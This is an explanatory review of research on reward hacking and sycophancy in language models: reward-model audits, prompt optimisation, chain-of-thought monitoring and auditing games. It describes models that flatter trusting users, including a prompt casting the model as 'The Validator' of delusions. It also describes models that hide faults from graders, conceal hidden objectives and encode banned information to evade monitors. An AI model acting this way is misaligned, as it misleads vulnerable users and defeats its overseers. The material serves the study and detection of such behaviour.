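Comparing rewards averaged over all users can hide a problem confined to a small group. In the environment where Biddulph and Carroll rewarded agreement with trusting users only, the best version scored 0.83 out of 1 on that reward but only 0.46 on what they call the true reward, which judges every answer by the standard for sceptics. The two rewards are identical for sceptics, so the whole gap of 0.37 comes from the trusting users, who made up half the population and therefore had a gap of 0.74 among them. If they had made up 2%, the same behaviour would have produced an overall gap of about 0.015, which would be easy to mistake for noise.

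A developer who doesn't know which users to plot separately can rank conversations by how far the reward exceeds the quality score. In 10,000 conversations, about 200 would come from a 2% minority, and most of the largest gaps should be among them. By reading those conversations, the developer might work out what the users have in common. Good answers that the judge wrongly marked as bad would also rank near the top, because they leave just as large a gap.

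The highest-rewarded conversations are also worth reading, even without a quality score, because training reinforces whatever they contain. A feature that is much more common in them than in a random sample will probably spread. The link between "bye" and hearts was such a warning sign, and it was in Meta's data before training began. Reviewers need the full record, including tool results, or a false booking will look like good service.

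### Testing a reward model with matched answers

A developer can test a reward model before using it to train anything. The test compares the scores it gives to pairs of answers to the same question, one good and one gamed, that are otherwise as alike as possible. If the gamed answers tend to score higher, training will tend to make them more common.

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 such pairs covering 13 kinds of gaming. Most of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For those, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and the good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure, and three law students checked the results. The gamed answers were on average only 1% longer, so a reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher can't explain much of any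 preference for them.

The researchers tested eight open reward models with between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters. Overall, the models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. The sycophancy category has three parts, with 70 test pairs in each:

| What the gamed answer does | Good answer preferred, average of eight models | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bends its reasoning towards the outcome the user seems to want | 84% | 51% | 99% |
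| Replaces the answer with legal disclaimers | 87% | 64% | 99% |
| Drops warranted hedges such as "likely" | 60% | 21% | 77% |

The top row is closest to feedback gaming. The worst model there did no better than chance, while a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 91%. But the most common weakness was a preference for false certainty. The reward model with the best overall score preferred the good answer in 99% of the top row's pairs but only 63% of the bottom row's. A developer who checked only the overall score, or only agreement with the user, would have missed this weakness.

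Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models. These models compute a score by multiplying the network's final internal state, h, by a fixed list of weights, w. The researchers took pairs in which a reward model had preferred the gamed answer and averaged the difference in h between the two answers, which gave a direction for each kind of gaming. They then subtracted the part of w that lay along those directions:

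new w = w − α · (part of w along the gaming directions)

α sets the strength of the edit. In the sycophancy category, the eight models' average preference for good answers rose from 77% to 90%. The test differs from that of Fein and colleagues, who could not remove the bias towards users' wrong answers without causing some other problem, so this apparently better result is not directly comparable. In the pairs about users' preferred outcomes, the answer that suits the user is always the worse one, so a reward model that marked down all agreement would do well. Liu and colleagues also did not train a language model against the edited reward models to see whether it became less sycophantic.

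An audit of this kind finds only the tricks that someone thought to write down. Developers could add answers from the model being trained, which may contain new ones. If the reward model also takes the user's history as input, they could score the same pair of answers under two different histories. A reward model that scores the honest answer higher for a sceptic and the flattering one higher for a trusting user rewards targeting, and developers can detect this before any model has learned to target users.

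### Putting the learned strategy into words

When training changes a model's weights, whatever it learns is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read. Biddulph and Carroll left the weights alone and optimised the system prompt. They used a method called GEPA, which repeats four steps:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from a pool that starts with a single simple one.
2. The model under instruction answers ten training tasks with that prompt, and the reward function scores the answers.
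3. A stronger model reads the prompt, the tasks, the answers and the scores, and writes a revised prompt.
4. If the revision earns more on the same ten tasks, GEPA scores it on 50 others and adds it to the pool.

GEPA picks only among prompts that did best on at least one of the 50 tasks, so that a single early success doesn't crowd out other ideas. The search ends after about 1,000 scored answers, while ordinary reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model.

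One of the three environments, called Targeted Sycophancy, was the test with trusting and sceptical users. The users' messages cover 25 kinds of delusion. For trusting users, the reward measured how fully the answer agreed, on a scale of 0 to 10. For sceptics, an AI judge looked for qualities such as a realistic explanation, empathy and specific facts.

The prompt that scored 0.83 explicitly tells the model to "profile the user" from its memory of them, and lists the signs of someone who acts on AI advice without checking it. The model should act as "The Validator" for these users, never expressing doubt and citing subjects such as quantum physics to support whatever they believe. For people who consult doctors or managers, it should act as "The Grounding Guide" and state that there is no credible evidence. With this prompt, the model agreed with 92% of the trusting users' delusions.

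Biddulph and Carroll compared such prompts with the reasoning that models wrote before answering, after reinforcement learning on the same reward. They looked only at cases where the model had gamed the reward, and asked whether the prompt or reasoning expressed an intention to agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Two people labelled a small sample from this environment. Both found the intention in 11 of 15 prompts. In 15 pieces of reasoning, one found it once and the other four times.

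In the larger comparison, an AI judge found the intention in 45% of the reasoning from trained models that agreed with more than 80% of trusting users' delusions. The researchers estimate that a stronger judge would have found it in about 75%, which is still clearly below the figure for prompts. The reasoning rarely included the more specific plan of sorting users by how much they trusted AI. The judge wrongly flagged only 2 of the 47 prompts that caused little or no gaming.

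### Removing the instructions

People can also edit a strategy they can read. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro delete the parts of the prompts that encouraged gaming and keep the rest. One prompt from the sycophancy environment had separate instructions for trusting and sceptical users. After editing, its instructions were to reject every such belief with compassion, explain the likely psychology and recommend professional help. Across the three environments, editing lowered the reward used in training, raised the true reward and reduced gaming.

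In these tests, Gemini knew exactly which behaviour to remove. A developer often won't, so the researchers repeated the test with only a general definition of reward hacking. This worked about as well in the sycophancy environment and in one where multiple-choice questions came with hints at wrong answers. It mostly failed in the third, a word puzzle in which the model had to criticise its own solution. The grader read the criticism, so the model scored higher if it kept quiet about its doubts:

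| Word puzzle | Answers that gamed the reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompt | 47% | 0.39 |
| Edited with a description of the gaming | 25% | 0.49 |
| Edited with a general definition | 43% | 0.41 |

Gemini had not removed instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that the user asked for a critique. Hiding faults from a judge resembles deceiving a user much more than following a hint does, so this failure matters more than the average suggests.

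Traces of a strategy can also remain in a prompt after editing. One prompt no longer included an instruction to validate delusions but still included one to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the model kept validating delusions with pseudoscience.

### What the prompts would miss

The models that wrote the prompts seemed to avoid proposing reward gaming, probably because of their safety training. In Targeted Sycophancy, only one of the nine runs that didn't encourage gaming produced prompts that gamed the reward more than 60% of the time. In most experiments, the researchers therefore told the prompt writer to look for ways to game the reward. They also tried showing it answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, so that the prompt would describe what that model had learned, but this helped significantly only in the word puzzle.

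A prompt also doesn't need to mention what the model already does. Yang and colleagues found that three open models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. An optimised prompt for such a model could get high approval without mentioning flattery.

Detection is also harder when gameable users are rare. If 2% of users are gameable, a batch of ten tasks has an 82% chance of containing none of them and less than a 2% chance of containing two or more. The prompt writer would seldom see enough of these users to notice a pattern. Developers could include more of the users they suspect are gameable, but they would have to identify the right kind of user first.

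Biddulph and Carroll chose forms of gaming simple enough for a model to carry out without reasoning, because its reasoning is least likely to reveal those. They don't expect prompts to have the same advantage with complicated exploits. In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so a company may still want to train the weights. Before training, it could run the search on its reward function to find out cheaply what the reward encourages.

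### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another model monitor it. Monitoring works well for some kinds of reward hacking, such as elaborate exploits in code, because the model has to work out the plan in writing. But agreeing with a user takes no planning, so a model can do it without mentioning the user in its reasoning.

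Even when the reasoning mentions the user, it can be hard to interpret. In one of Biddulph and Carroll's examples, the model noted which option the user favoured and set out to work out the reasons for it. It ended up choosing the same option, but it never gave the user's belief as its reason. Two AI judges disagreed on 38% of the reasoning they read from the sycophancy environment, compared with 10% of the optimised prompts.

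Models can also use reasoning to justify sycophantic answers. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models and found that reasoning generally made their final answers less sycophantic. In some cases, though, it hid the sycophancy behind a justification that contained a calculation error, a contradiction or a one-sided argument. Models gave in more often on subjective questions and when the pressure came from an authority. In three open models, the tendency to agree shifted during the reasoning, so a monitor that checks only the opening lines could miss sycophancy that appears later.

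These justifications resemble the motivated reasoning that Williams and colleagues found in their therapy model, which nearly always wrote that it was acting for the user's good. A monitor that looks for an admitted wish to please will miss both. It has a better chance if it looks for arguments that change direction without a reason. *Talked Out of the Truth* lists signs of this for questions about images:

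- The model describes the image in a way that fits the user's mistake.
- It treats the user's belief as a reason to reconsider, without testing the belief against the image.
- It reaches the right answer and then switches to the user's without citing new evidence.
- It acknowledges the right answer and then constructs an interpretation that suits the user.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses these signs to classify reasoning written under pressure from a user. They could also apply to reasoning about a document or a set of accounts, but only where there is evidence to check the reasoning against, and there is much less evidence for checking advice about a marriage.

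A more general method is to change the information a model gets about the user and see whether its answer changes. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a test in which a model helps someone make a decision or gives its view on a policy. The prompt also reveals the user's preference, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails or browsing history. The researchers check whether the model's decision shifts towards that preference, and whether a monitor can detect the shift from the reasoning alone. If the answer shifts but the reasoning discusses only the merits, the reasoning omits part of the cause.

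Telling models that someone is watching doesn't solve this problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that doing so made their reasoning only 1.1 percentage points more open, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting reward hacking than for ruling it out. If a model writes that it will agree because this user never checks, the developer has a strong lead. If it writes nothing of the kind, that is weak evidence against simple flattery and somewhat better evidence against schemes that need several steps. Training a model not to write such things would be risky, because it might continue the behaviour without mentioning it. In the loan task by Farquhar and colleagues, a model penalised for mentioning nationality learned to convey nationality through tone.

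### The auditing game

Testing these methods on a model known to game its reward would make them easier to trust. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model by training it to exploit systematic errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. They then challenged four teams of researchers to discover what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the construction with Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring film recommendations, needless decimal places and chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of these biases. The model also began to exploit the remaining five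 more often, which suggests that it had learned to seek whatever reward models score highly and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this behaviour when questioned.

Before that last step, the model would explain under questioning that its odd habits came from biases in reward models. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the AI questioner already knew the secret. Having the model write the user's next message also failed, as did having it continue a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely. On the original model, these two indirect methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively.

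Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features that people can sometimes interpret. One feature was active when the model exploited any of the biases and when it read the documents describing them. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded to chemistry and technology. The researchers did not run an auditing game, in which a team looks for a model's problem without being told what it is, so they don't know whether such a team would have understood the feature.

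Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, tested an AI investigator on the original game. The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal features. It found the objective in only 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Examining the internal features and searching the training data were key to winning. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the investigator.

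### From reward models to people

The hidden objective in the game was to please a reward model, and its symptoms, such as adding chocolate to savoury recipes, were easy to recognise as odd. A model that has learned to please people is harder to spot, because it produces warmth, confidence and agreement, as a good assistant often does. The training data in the game also included documents that spelled out the objective, which a data search could find, whereas a company's feedback data contains only conversations and ratings. A model that learned to flatter from thumbs-up ratings alone may also have no objective that it could report.

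*AuditBench* is closer to the case of human users, because four of the 14 behaviours planted in its models concern them: constant flattery, steering conversations towards emotional attachment, deferring to users who are wrong, and giving Anthropic researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong.

The investigator reliably found flattery and emotional bonding by chatting with the model, because both showed in ordinary answers. It identified deference in only 17 of 64 attempts by chatting, but in 41 of 64 when it could also read a set of automated audits with longer conversations. It rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools for examining the model's internal activity helped.

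One tool did reveal the special treatment, in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models. It had the model write many messages from imaginary users, some of whom mentioned that they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then claimed to work for various employers in its own messages and saw the model's behavior change. This is the most encouraging result for the problem of unknown traits, because the model supplied the trait the investigator needed to test.

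This may not carry over to a model trained on real feedback. Half of the conversations used to train one of the two models displayed the planted behaviour, so users from Anthropic were probably common in them. A 2% minority would appear far less often among imaginary users, and nothing would make it stand out. The tools in general also helped much less on models trained on example conversations and then given the stricter of two kinds of training against confessing. Feedback training wouldn't normally include that step, so a model that games its users might be easier to question than these were. But it could also be harder to audit, because its behaviour would come from millions of ordinary ratings, and the narrow training used to plant a behaviour tends to leave clearer traces inside a model.
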